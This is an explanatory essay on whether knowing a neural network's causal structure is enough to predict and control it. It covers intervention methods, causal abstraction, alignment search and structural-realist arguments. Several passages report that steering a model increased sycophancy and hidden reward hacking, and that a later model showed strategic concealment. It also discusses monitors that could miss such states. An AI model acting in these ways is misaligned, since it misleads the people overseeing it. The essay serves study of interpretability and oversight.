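# Whether knowing a neural network's causal structure is enough to control it

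## What counts as structure, as an internal state and as control

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers choose an architecture, and a training procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time until the function does well on a large body of examples. Large language models, the kind of network behind chat assistants, are trained mostly on human writing to predict what comes next. Training does not reveal how the resulting function works. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain this by examining and altering a network's internal parts.

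Many people in the field hope that an account of a network's inner workings will let developers predict what it will do and change it where they need to. Researchers can already map which internal parts affect which others, often without knowing what those parts stand for. They disagree about how well such a map lets developers predict and control the network.

### Complete knowledge at the lowest level

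Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a network's developer knows every weight, can compute the output for any input, can repeat any experiment, and can set any internal quantity to any value with arbitrary precision. They compare this to a physicist who knows all the particles and forces and can move each atom at will. Yet the developer often cannot say what the network will do on a new input before running it.

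Size is only part of what makes neural networks hard to understand. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group, has shown this with *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They put substantial effort into another with 432, which gets 95.3% of lists of ten random numbers right, but understood it only partly. They found that five of its 16 internal units track the largest number so far, in some cases leaving out a recent entry. Most of the other eleven have dense connections to one another, and ARC could not use its partial account to estimate accurately how often the whole network errs.

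The developer therefore already has the complete low-level structure, and it is not enough. Millière and Buckner make the same point about language models in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*. One could write out the whole network as a single enormous formula without explaining anything about its behaviour in a given context. The developer lacks a shorter description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define structure as compressibility. A system has structure if one can describe the process that generates the observations in fewer bits than the observations themselves. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long table of a pendulum's positions. But a short description isn't always useful, since a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand. The structural knowledge that matters here is therefore a compressed account of which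 internal variables affect which others, and how, in a form that a person or a tool can use.

One network may have several such accounts. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that complex systems rarely have one correct division into parts. A biologist can study cells or organs, and neither is the true level. Williams and colleagues think researchers should likewise judge a division of a network by how well it helps them understand, predict and intervene for their particular purpose. If this is right, whether structural knowledge is enough depends on what it is for.

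### The tools, with one example

In April 2026, researchers at Anthropic published *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026), a study of the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave the model a message from a user who says that someone is trying to break into the apartment and that the phone is almost dead. The message contains no word for fear, but an internal pattern that the researchers had labelled "afraid" became active.

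That pattern is a direction in the model's activations, the numbers a network computes while processing an input. Unlike the weights, activations change from one input to the next. At each layer, a language model computes a list of activations for each word or part of a word, and one can picture that list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a pattern across many units, and the further the point lies in that direction, the more active the pattern is.

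Sofroniew and colleagues found the "afraid" direction by having the model write short stories about characters who feel a given emotion, with twelve stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the activations over the stories for each word, subtracted the average across emotions, and removed the main patterns of variation that also occur in neutral text. They then tested whether such directions respond to more than frightening vocabulary. In one test, a user reports taking either 1,000 mg of Tylenol, a painkiller, or 8,000 mg, a life-threatening dose, so the two prompts differ by only one digit. A neighbouring direction, "terrified", was clearly more active for the larger dose, but only in the later layers, where the model has combined the number with its context.

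A causal variable is any quantity that one could set differently and thereby change something else. Activation along the "terrified" direction and the activation of a single unit are both candidates. Millière and Buckner use the philosopher James Woodward's test, under which X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, with everything else held fixed.

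Researchers can carry out that test in a network. An intervention sets an internal variable to a chosen value and lets the rest of the network run as usual. In an interchange intervention, also called activation patching, the chosen value is the one the variable takes on a different input. For example, researchers could store the level of "terrified" from the 8,000 mg prompt, put it into a run on the 1,000 mg prompt, and see whether the reply becomes an overdose warning. If it does, the reply depends on something this variable carries.

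A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property off the activations. It can succeed even where the network doesn't use the information, which Millière and Buckner compare to recovering a word from the ripples its letters made when thrown into a pond. A probe can also fail to generalise. Sofroniew and colleagues trained one to read off a character's emotion from dialogues, including some in which the character hides it. Its accuracy ranged from 39% to 83%, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But when they ran it over ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. The probe had probably learned quirks of its training dialogues.

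A steering vector is a fixed direction added to a model's activations to shift its behaviour. If *h* is the list of activations and *v* the direction, steering replaces *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. Sofroniew and colleagues asked a model to choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Adding a "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding a "hostile" direction lowered it by 303.

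The "afraid" direction came from labeled stories, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find directions without labels. An SAE is a second model that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary, *h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …, with nearly all the coefficients at zero for any one input. Trained on enough text, it might find a direction that is active on break-in messages without anyone specifying that concept in advance. Each direction in the dictionary is called a feature, and people or another model usually label it after looking at the texts on which it is most active. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that anyone who uses an SAE has already made two theoretical assumptions, that concepts lie along straight lines and that they are active only rarely.

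A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers claim carries out one task. In the Tylenol case, a circuit would run from the parts that detect the digit, through those that combine it with the drug's name, to those that change the reply. Researchers test such a claim by replacing the components one by one and observing the output. A circuit diagram that showed every arrow but had no labels would be purely structural knowledge.

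### Encoding, content and intrinsic nature

Such a diagram gives each state's causal role, meaning what causes the state and what effects it has. Someone who has the diagram can still be ignorant of other things about a state, such as the one mentioned earlier that is active when a prompt contains a threat.

One may not know an internal state's encoding, which is how its values are laid out in the activations. Someone who compared the model's replies to the two Tylenol doses could reasonably conclude that something inside it distinguishes danger from safety, but wouldn't know where to find it or whether it lies along a line. Sofroniew and colleagues had this problem when they looked for a lasting record of a character's emotional state, one that stays active while the conversation is about something else. They found no reliable one. They suspect that if such a record exists, the model encodes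 it non-linearly or leaves it implicit in the stored material that its attention mechanism looks up from earlier text.

Researchers can also know how a state is encoded but be unsure of its representational content, or what the state is about. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) argues that this is true of the emotion directions. Averaging over stories about frightened people will recover whatever in the activations accompanies fear in human writing. That could be the concept of fear, but it could equally be part of a description of the situation, such as how few options are left, whether anyone is watching, and whether the damage is reversible. Both readings fit most of the published results, including the success of steering.

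If the directions capture only the emotional aspect of a richer description, a monitor built on them will miss dangerous situations that lack that aspect. Peiris proposes a test on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, for which Anthropic reported episodes of strategic concealment. Anthropic analysed those episodes with SAE features but published no emotion readings for them. If the emotion readings stayed flat while features for concealment were strongly active, that would count against the emotional interpretation.

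Williams and colleagues use philosophers' terms to distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal pattern itself, from its content, and they complain that interpretability researchers use "feature" for both. They use deception to show why a developer might care about content. On the standard definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause a false belief, so a developer who wants to find deception inside a network is looking for states with a particular content, and a list of vehicles alone would not show which states have it.

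A state's intrinsic nature is what it is apart from its causal role, for example whether it is felt. Sofroniew and colleagues say that they do not address whether a language model can have subjective experience. Locating the "afraid" direction and agreeing that it stands for fear would not answer that question. A proof that nothing in a language model is felt would also leave open which direction responds to threats, and whether that direction stands for fear or for danger.

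The distinction between causal role and content is not sharp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Harding under which a pattern of activations represents a property: the pattern carries information about the property, the network uses that information, and the pattern can misrepresent, so that patching it in from another input makes the network mistake one case for another. Researchers can check all three with probes and interventions. Anyone who accepts these conditions as sufficient will think that content can be worked out almost entirely from enough knowledge of the structure and some knowledge of the inputs. Others will think that a pattern could meet all three conditions without representing the property.

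### Three grades of control

Control means predicting and changing what a model does. It does not include the filters, permissions and other security measures that a company may put around the model. Different degrees of control require different knowledge.

The most modest grade of control is predicting how a network behaves on untested inputs. A developer can't run the network on every input, so ARC compares two ways of estimating how often a network is right. One is to deduce the rate from the weights, and the other is to try random inputs and count. One of ARC's networks has ten weights and picks the smaller of two numbers, with about one error in 13,000. ARC worked out that rate from the weights in a handful of operations, whereas counting would have taken tens of thousands of trials. For the network with 432 weights, ARC says that even matching random trials with the same amount of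 computation would be a major research breakthrough.

Changing behaviour as intended and without side effects is a separate matter. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model towards the happy, loving and calm directions, it became more sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. Steering it away from them made it harsher. Steering also affected reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Peiris observes that adding "desperate" or subtracting "calm" increased reward hacking, but only subtracting "calm" produced visibly agitated text. A developer who judged the "desperate" intervention by the tone of the output would have missed the increase.

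People can change a model without being able to predict its behavior, by trying different strengths of an intervention until the results look right. But the intervention may not work as intended on inputs that nobody tried.

The most demanding grade is to guarantee a bound, such as that a model will recommend a dangerous dose in fewer than one conversation in a million for a stated range of users and questions. ARC's analysis of the ten-weight network comes close to this, because the network's function breaks into a few linear pieces and the researchers went through them all, covering every pair of numbers. The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of processing steps, so the method is unworkable for much deeper networks. A guarantee may also cap the rate of failure without showing which inputs will fail.

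Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that a rough explanation may be enough to monitor or steer a model, but that guarantees require a much more precise one. They also caution that an explanation of a network, however precise, covers only the network. Users deal with a product that may also include search tools, several models and repeated attempts at an answer, so what is true of the network may not be true of the product.

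### Four views

Some hold that a good enough map of what affects what in a network is all one needs to predict and control it. They can draw on causal abstraction, a formal account of when a simple causal model and a network agree under matching interventions, and on structural realism, the thesis that science gives us knowledge of structure but not of intrinsic natures. Critics reply that such a map is uninformative until one specifies how the network encodes the map's variables, because almost any map can be made to fit if the encoding can be chosen freely. Others hold that control requires knowing what internal states represent, since much of what developers want to prevent, such as deception, is defined by content. Still others think control requires little knowledge of internals, because developers can train, test and correct a model by its behaviour.

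## The view that causal structure is enough

The case for this view begins with an account of causal knowledge. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. James Woodward's test for a direct cause relies on this difference, since it is based on what an intervention would change. He also holds that a causal explanation should let us work out what would have happened if things had been different.

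Millière and Buckner (2024) argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that an account of a system's mechanism, unlike a mere description of its regularities, shows where one could manipulate the system. Pharmacologists can aim a drug at a receptor because they know the receptor's place in a chain of causes, and geneticists find out what a gene does by removing it.

On Woodward's account, the view is almost true by definition. Someone who knows what would happen under every intervention on a network can predict it and knows how to change it, and it is hard to see what knowing meanings would add. But a developer who has all the weights already has this knowledge in principle, and ARC's small networks show that it can be of little use. Defenders of the view therefore need a much smaller causal model and a precise standard for when its predictions match the network's behavior.

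### Relations without natures

Structural realism offers a reason to think that knowledge of relations can be enough. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, traces it to Bertrand Russell, who argued in the 1920s that science reveals only the structural properties of reality. John Worrall took it up in 1989 to address the worry that today's theories may be wrong about what exists, as many past theories were even though they predicted well. He replied that a theory's mathematical structure tends to survive even when scientists abandon the entities it assumed. In his main example, Augustin Fresnel worked out how much light a surface reflects by assuming that light is a vibration in an elastic ether. Physicists later gave up the ether, but Fresnel's equations also follow from Maxwell's theory of the electromagnetic field.

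Fresnel could predict what glass would do to a beam of light even though he was mistaken about what light is. Electrical engineers work with a similar gap, since physics describes how charge behaves but not what it is apart from that behaviour. If science normally works this way, a developer who can't tell whether a network's internal state is felt is no worse off than other engineers.

The argument is good when it is about intrinsic nature, but weaker when it is about content. Charge doesn't represent anything, so the success of physics is no evidence that one can control a system of representations without knowing what they represent.

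The argument also doesn't require realism about causal structure, the view that it exists independently and can be discovered. Culcu classified five papers on machine learning by their implicit philosophy. None took the realist view, and three treated structure as a human construct for organising and predicting. The sample is tiny, and one person classified all the papers. A developer could accept that structure is a construct and still hold that causal structure is enough, because a construct that correctly predicts the effects of interventions is as useful as a discovery.

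### When a small causal model describes a network

Philosophers faced the problem of matching a small model to a large system when they asked what it takes for a physical object to implement a computation. An early answer was that an object implements a computation if its states can be mapped onto the computation's states so that the transitions match. This condition is too easy to satisfy, because with a contrived enough mapping, almost any object counts as implementing almost any computation.

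David Chalmers proposed a stricter condition. He described computations as automata whose state is a list of components, rather than a single item as in earlier accounts. To implement such an automaton, a system must divide into parts that correspond to the components and affect one another as the automaton's rules specify. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, keep the idea that implementation mirrors causal structure and use the mathematics of causal models to define this mirroring.

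A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a rule for each variable that computes its value from the values of others. The example in Geiger, Harding and Icard is a circuit with seven variables, four of which are inputs, A₁ to A₄. B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ are equal and 0 if they differ, and B₂ compares A₃ and A₄ in the same way. The output C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

The circuit solves a task that psychologists call hierarchical equality. Given two pairs of items, it must say whether the items match in both pairs or differ in both. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not shown that they can. Some researchers took success at the task as a sign of symbolic thought and doubted that neural networks could generalise on it. An intervention on the circuit replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value. For example, if B₂ is set to 1, A₃ and A₄ no longer influence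 it.

Geiger, Harding and Icard then write down a small network that does the same task. It has four inputs, two rows of four hidden units, and one output. The units in the first row compute

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃).

The sum h₁ + h₂ is the size of the difference between the first two inputs, which one can call *a*, and h₃ + h₄ is the difference between the last two, *b*. The second row computes max(0, *a* − *b*), max(0, *b* − *a*), *a* and *b*, and the output combines them as

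y = max(0, |*a* − *b*| − 0.99*a* − 0.99*b*).

An output y of zero means "yes" and a positive y means "no". If both pairs match, every term is zero, so y is zero. If only the first pair differs, y is 0.01*a*, which is just above zero. If both pairs differ by similar amounts, the subtracted terms are larger than |*a* − *b*| and y is zero again.

Comparing the network with the circuit requires a translation between them. B₁ corresponds to the pair of units h₁ and h₂. It is 1 when they are equal, which happens only when both are zero, and 0 otherwise. B₂ corresponds to h₃ and h₄ in the same way. C is 1 when y is zero. The second row of hidden units corresponds to nothing in the circuit.

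The test is an interchange intervention, which runs the network on a base input but gives h₁ and h₂ the values they have on a source input. The output should match the circuit's output on the base input when B₁ has its value from the source input. The published circuit accepts only zeros and ones, but the arithmetic is easier to follow with other small whole numbers.

| Run | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | y | B₁, B₂ | C |
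|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 1, 3, 3) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Source (0, 2, 3, 3) | 0, 2 | 0, 0 | 0.02 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Base, with h₁ and h₂ from the source | 0, 2 | 0, 0 | 0.02 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Another base (1, 1, 3, 5) | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 0.02 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| That base, with h₁ and h₂ from the source | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |

On the first base input, the swap changes the output from "yes" to "no", as the circuit predicts. The second base input is a harder test because the network's answers to the base and source inputs alone give no reason to expect the result. Both inputs produce "no", but the swap produces "yes" because both pairs now differ.

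Geiger, Harding and Icard print the last two weights in the output formula as +0.99. The missing minus signs must be a misprint, because without them the network would output 3.96 on (0, 2, 3, 5), which is wrong. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a larger version of the example, and its formula includes the minus signs.

The match fails on some inputs, such as (0, 200, 0, 1), where both pairs differ but y is 0.01 and the network wrongly outputs "no". The circuit correctly describes the network only when neither difference is more than 199 times the other. A claim that a causal model describes a network always needs a stated range of inputs and interventions.

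### The general condition

Geiger, Harding and Icard state the requirement in one line:

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the low-level model, here the network, and H is the high-level model, here the circuit. The letter i stands for an intervention on the network, such as giving it the input (1, 1, 3, 3) and holding h₁ at 0 and h₂ at 2. L_i is the network under that intervention, and Run(L_i) is the list of all its variables' resulting values. The function τ (tau) translates such a list into values for the circuit's variables.

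On the right, ω (omega) translates the intervention, so ω(i) is "give the circuit this input and hold B₁ at 0". H_ω(i) is the circuit with that intervention in place, and Run computes the result. The equation therefore compares intervening on the network, running it and translating the outcome with translating the intervention first and then running the circuit. If both give the same values for every intervention that ω covers, H is an exact transformation of L.

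Both functions may be partial, meaning that some activations and interventions have no translation. But every value and intervention in the circuit must be the translation of something in the network, so the circuit can't contain variables that correspond to nothing.

In a constructive abstraction, the translation gives each high-level variable its own set of low-level variables, with no overlap between sets, and a rule for computing its value from that set. The equality circuit is a constructive abstraction of the hand-built network. *Causal Abstraction* shows that any such translation can be broken down into three operations: dropping variables (the second row), merging variables (h₁ with h₂), and merging values (every unequal pair of values becomes 0).

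Trained networks seldom divide so neatly. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a network that computes whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1. Its hidden units compute h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, and it outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. It is right on all four possible input pairs.

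The weights rotate the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, so the network holds the two inputs separately, but along directions that run between its units. If h₁ held the first input and h₂ the second, copying h₁ from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) would produce "true". Instead, the sum is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network outputs "false". If one rotates the activations back and makes the swap along the new axes, the network outputs "true".

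A rotation of this kind is a translation, which is a one-to-one redescription of the low-level model L in new variables. H is an abstraction-under-translation of L if we can translate L and then group the result to get H. Geiger, Harding and Icard propose this as a necessary condition for saying that a system implements a computation, and are inclined to accept it as an analysis of implementation.

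They put no limit on how complicated the translation may be, and many people will find their example hard to accept. In a second circuit, D₁ records whether the first pair matches, D₂ records the answer to the whole task, and C copies D₂. No variable records whether the second pair matches, but if B₂ is defined as 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal, the second circuit translates into the original. Setting B₁ to 1 then means holding D₁ at 1 and rewiring D₂ so that it compares only the second pair.

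Geiger, Harding and Icard allow interventions that rewrite rules in this way, provided that they combine as ordinary settings do. If two interventions concern different variables, their order must not matter, and if they concern the same variable, the later one must replace the earlier. The interventions then work like a set of dials, and someone can adjust one without disturbing the others.

### Finding the translation by training

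Nobody can work out the right rotation for a trained network by hand, so Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find it automatically.

1. Train a network on the task and write down the high-level causal model that it might implement.
2. Make a set of examples, each with a base input, one or more source inputs, a high-level variable to replace, and the output the high-level model gives after the replacement.
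3. Choose a layer of the network and decide how many directions each high-level variable may occupy. Begin with arbitrary directions.
4. Run the network on the base input, replace its activations along those directions with the source's, let the run continue, and compare the output with the one the high-level model gives.
5. Adjust the directions by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch. The network's weights and the high-level model stay fixed throughout.

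For one variable and one source, the replacement in step 4 is

*h*_new = *h*_base + *R*ᵀ(*R* *h*_source − *R* *h*_base).

The rows of *R* are the directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others. *R* *h* gives the position of the activations along them, and *R*ᵀ converts a change in that position back into a change in the units. The activations keep their base values in every direction at right angles to these rows.

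Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. An IIA of 1 over all the relevant interventions means that the high-level model describes the network exactly in that range. If the base and source are always the same input, the replacement changes nothing and IIA is ordinary accuracy on the task. A network can therefore always be right on the task and still have a low IIA when the base and source differ, as the example with the rotated inputs shows.

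The original experiments, from 2023, used small networks. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a three-layer network on hierarchical equality, with random vectors as the objects, until it was always right on new vectors. DAS found directions in the first layer with an IIA of up to 1.00 for the circuit with both equality variables. A brute-force search over groups of individual units reached 0.60, and a version of the DAS solution restricted to individual units reached 0.73. The DAS figures are each the best of three runs, measured on the data used to train the directions, so they don't show how well the alignment would hold on new inputs.

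The same search gave poor results where the hypothesis was wrong. Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried a different high-level model, whose only intermediate variable is the identity of the first object. It also solves the task perfectly, but its IIA stayed between 0.49 and 0.55 in every layer, where guessing would give about 0.5. The two equality variables also became hard to find in later layers, with an IIA of at most 0.67 in the second and 0.53 in the third.

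Geiger, Wu and colleagues also applied DAS to untrained networks with random weights, whose answers were no better than chance. DAS failed on small networks, but IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. They take this as a check that DAS can't construct new behaviour from random structure. The rise in IIA also shows that a search over a large enough hidden layer can find directions that imitate an algorithm the network never learned.

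Later versions of the method relaxed some of the choices. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced *Boundless DAS*, which learns how many directions a variable needs. Researchers used it to study how the language model Alpaca judges whether a price lies between two numbers. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general form of DAS, in which any learnable and invertible function can replace the rotation.

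In 2024 several of the researchers behind DAS turned its intervention into a training method, representation fine-tuning (ReFT). Fine-tuning normally adjusts a model's weights. ReFT leaves them alone and trains a small edit to the activations, which in its best-known version is

*h*_new = *h* + *R*ᵀ(*W* *h* + *b* − *R* *h*).

ReFT uses the DAS formula but computes the new position along the chosen directions with a trained function of the current activations, *W* *h* + *b*, instead of taking it from a source input. The training objective also differs. Training adjusts *R*, *W* and *b* until the model produces the outputs that the developer wants, without using a high-level causal model to supply the target.

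ReFT is good evidence that an intervention designed to explain a network can also control it, even if nobody knows what the edited directions represent. But a developer can use ReFT without knowing the network's causal structure, so its success supports the view that control requires little knowledge of internals at least as much as it supports the view that causal structure is enough.

### The relabelling argument

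Replacing the variable names in a causal model of a network, such as "threat" and "same shape", with numbers doesn't change the model's predictions about any intervention. For example, if B₁, B₂ and C in the equality circuit are renamed node 5, node 6 and node 7, then node 7 is still 0 when node 5 is held at 0 and node 6 is 1.

*Causal Abstraction* proves the stronger result that any one-to-one translation of a model is an exact transformation, even if it mixes several old variables into each new one instead of just renaming them. For every setting of the new variables, some intervention on the old model has the same outcome, and these interventions combine in the same orderly way.

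Defenders of the view can argue that predicting and controlling a network is a matter of knowing what each intervention on it would do. Renaming the variables in a causal model does not change the results it predicts for any intervention. The model records what a variable represents only in the variable's name, so they can conclude that knowing what it represents does not help to predict or control the network.

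The argument implies that it makes no practical difference whether the "terrified" direction, one of the emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, stands for fear or for a dangerous situation. Adding the direction has the same effects under either label. Peiris objected that a monitor built on such directions would miss dangerous situations that lack an emotional side. A defender can answer that this is a fact about which inputs activate the direction, so the causal map should include it, and that the label is optional once it does.

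The answer is a good one for internal states, but the argument has trouble with the network's inputs and outputs. A developer who wants to stop a network from advising someone to take a dangerous dose has to recognise such advice in the output, and a list of numbered nodes doesn't help with that. Geiger, Harding and Icard assume from the start that the inputs and outputs already have meaning, so the argument can at most show that control doesn't require knowing the content of the states between them.

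It also assumes that the encoding is known. To follow the instruction "Set node 5 to 0", someone must know that node 5 is the pair h₁ and h₂, and that any two unequal values count as 0. The colleague who changed the names kept the table showing how to carry out each intervention. Someone who lost that table couldn't carry out the interventions, even with a correct diagram.

The argument leaves out that labels also help a developer with an incomplete map decide which experiment to run next. A developer can think of many more experiments for a node labeled "records whether the first pair matches" than for one labeled "node 5". Defenders can accept this, since a label can help someone discover causal structure without being part of that structure. But every map of a large model is incomplete, so labels may help a great deal in practice.

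Geiger, Harding and Icard reach a conclusion close to that of the relabelling argument. They say that if a high-level model is an abstraction-under-translation of a network, this guarantees perfect control of the network relative to the questions that can be expressed in the high-level model. That qualification is important. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude towards "happy", it became more sycophantic. A causal model that covered only Claude's preferences between activities could have predicted exactly how the steering would change those preferences, but it would have had no variable for the sycophancy.

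The guarantee also holds only in principle. Woodward requires that an intervention be possible, but a developer needs one they can carry out. Some translations would require rewriting a network's internal rules in ways that nobody knows how to compute.

### Content from causal role

People who think that content matters can still accept that structure comes first if they think that content follows from structure. Philosophers have defended versions of this functionalist idea for decades. Daniel Dennett wrote in 1978 that the content of an internal state must depend on its function in the system.

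Geiger, Harding and Icard apply it to the circuit. Suppose A₃ and A₄ stand for the expressions on two faces and C stands for the answer to the task. B₂ is 1 exactly when the expressions match, and the rest of the circuit uses it as a signal of whether they match. B₂ therefore represents that the two faces have the same expression, and no further fact seems to be needed for this. If the circuit is an abstraction of a network, the units that correspond to B₂ also represent this. In the hand-built network, h₃ and h₄ together represent sameness of expression, though neither does so alone.

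If this is right, a developer who has an unlabelled circuit diagram and knows what the inputs and outputs mean could work inward to determine what each internal part represents. Some philosophers go further and say that causal role is all there is to content. Geiger, Harding and Icard don't commit themselves to that view, and the inference requires only that causal role, together with the meaning of the inputs and outputs, is enough to determine the content of what lies between.

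An experiment by Geiger, Wu and colleagues shows how this can work and how it can mislead. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". Using DAS, they found directions in the ninth layer that behaved exactly like a variable for whether the first word entails the second, with an IIA of 1.00. That result alone would suggest that BERT represents the relation between the words.

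They then held the first rotation fixed and searched within those directions for something simpler, finding a smaller set that carried the identity of one word alone, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The original directions therefore recorded two separate words rather than a relation, which a later part of the network could work out from those words. The same search on the equality network gave an IIA of at most 0.51, so that network had apparently discarded the identities and kept only the relation.

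Further causal experiments corrected the label without any independent theory of content, which a defender can cite as support. But the first result was a perfect score, and nothing in it showed that a second search was necessary. A developer who infers content from a causal model can therefore be wrong even if the model passes every test the developer thought to run.

Errors in the network raise a different difficulty. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that the equality circuit describes almost perfectly, except that one unequal pair puts it into the state it normally enters for equal pairs. Under this circuit, the network seems to misrepresent that pair as equal. But a circuit with the exception built into B₂ would describe the network without error, and under that circuit the network represents everything correctly.

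We can therefore say that the network made a mistake only if we prefer the simpler, less accurate circuit. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest possible reasons to prefer it, such as that simpler algorithms may predict new cases better, or that the larger system treats the output as an error and tends to correct it. These reasons are sensible, but the first concerns what makes a description useful as well as what the network does. A developer who wants to know what a state represents, and not just what it does on the cases tested so far, needs a way to choose between causal models that fit the network about equally well.

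Geiger, Harding and Icard limit their own claim for much the same reason. For one precisely specified behaviour of one system at one time, they find it hard to imagine what more an explanation could need than an abstraction-under-translation. But developers almost always want to know more than that, usually what a model will do on untried inputs or after further training. For that purpose, Geiger, Harding and Icard say, neither implementation nor representation understood purely through causal role is enough. The translation also has to pick out states that the system relies on when it handles something new.

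## The view that structure says nothing until an encoding is fixed

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell claimed that science reveals only structure. A year later, the mathematician Max Newman objected that this claim is almost empty. If all we know is that some relation with a certain structure holds among certain things, he argued, we know little more than how many things there are.

Suppose someone reports that some relation arranges four objects, a, b, c and d, in a chain. In mathematics, a relation is just a set of ordered pairs, so {(a, b), (b, c), (c, d)} is a relation, and it links the objects in a chain whether they are coins, planets or people. The report is therefore true of any four objects.

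A description of structure would be more informative if it named the relation. For example, "each is the parent of the next" is false of most groups of four people. But someone who knows that the relation is parenthood knows more than its structure. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman.

Later structural realists conceded less. Ioannis Votsis argued in 2003 that Newman had not shown structural claims to be uninformative. He also drew on W. V. Quine's view that what a theory refers to is settled only relative to a way of translating it, and suggested that structural knowledge may be the most we can hope for. In 2017, Robert Smithson replied by returning to the original motivation for structural realism, that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories got nothing right. An arbitrary list of pairs doesn't explain why a theory predicts well, so the argument from success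 gives us reason to believe only in relations that do explain it, and claims about those relations can be false.

The arrows in a causal map of a neural network stand for causation, and researchers can test them by intervening. The map therefore seems less vulnerable to Newman's objection than Russell's claim, which left the relation unspecified. But researchers still have to choose which patterns of activations count as the variables that the arrows connect. That choice may give them as much freedom as Newman had in choosing a relation between given objects.

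### Rocks and walls that compute

Philosophers of mind met this problem when arguing about whether the mind is a computer. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple kind of program that moves between a limited number of states. One such program alternates between two states, A and B. If we watch a rock for four seconds, small outside influences keep changing it, so each second it is in a slightly different physical state, which we can label r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄. If we define A as "r₁ or r₃" and B as "r₂ or r₄", the rock goes through A, B, A and B, just as the program does. In 1992 John Searle similarly said that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar under some description of its molecules.

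The rock matches only what the program did during those four seconds. The match leaves open what the rock would do if it were put into state B early, or if the program had an input and that input were different. Chalmers meant his condition on how an object's parts affect one another to exclude such cases, and many philosophers thought that it or a similar condition did. Causal abstraction is stricter still, because it requires a match under every intervention the translation covers.

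Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this is still not strict enough if the translation can be anything at all. The translation, called an alignment map, turns a network's activations into the variables of a simpler model. They allow any map that redescribes each layer's activations one-to-one in the same number of new variables. They consider only interventions that give a variable a value it could take on some input, as an interchange intervention does.

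### Any algorithm for any network

Their Theorem 1 states that any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, given five assumptions.

1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts and digital images meet this condition, but inputs made of arbitrary real numbers do not.
2. Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
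3. In every layer, and for every possible answer, some setting of the activations makes the network give that answer without a tie.
4. The network is wide and deep enough for each variable of the algorithm to have a unit of its own, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task on every input.

Some networks violate the second assumption. In the hand-built equality network, for example, the inputs (1, 1, 3, 3) and (2, 2, 3, 3) both set all the units in the first row to zero. But Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, satisfy the assumption with probability one when their weights are random and rounding is ignored. The third assumption can also fail, since a language model may be unable to produce certain words, though this seems to be rare in practice.

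The proof builds the map one layer at a time, as the equality circuit can illustrate. A layer in a larger network might have to hold B₁ and B₂, with one new variable to spare. Because only countably many lists of activations can occur in this layer and there are uncountably many real numbers, the map can give each list its own code number in each of the three new variables. For example, the input (1, 1, 3, 5) might have the codes 17.1, 17.2 and 17.3, and the input (0, 2, 3, 3) the codes 42.1, 42.2 and 42.3. From 42.1 alone, one can look up the input and see that its first pair differs, so the first new variable can serve as B₁. The second can likewise serve as B₂, and the third carries the information forward to later layers.

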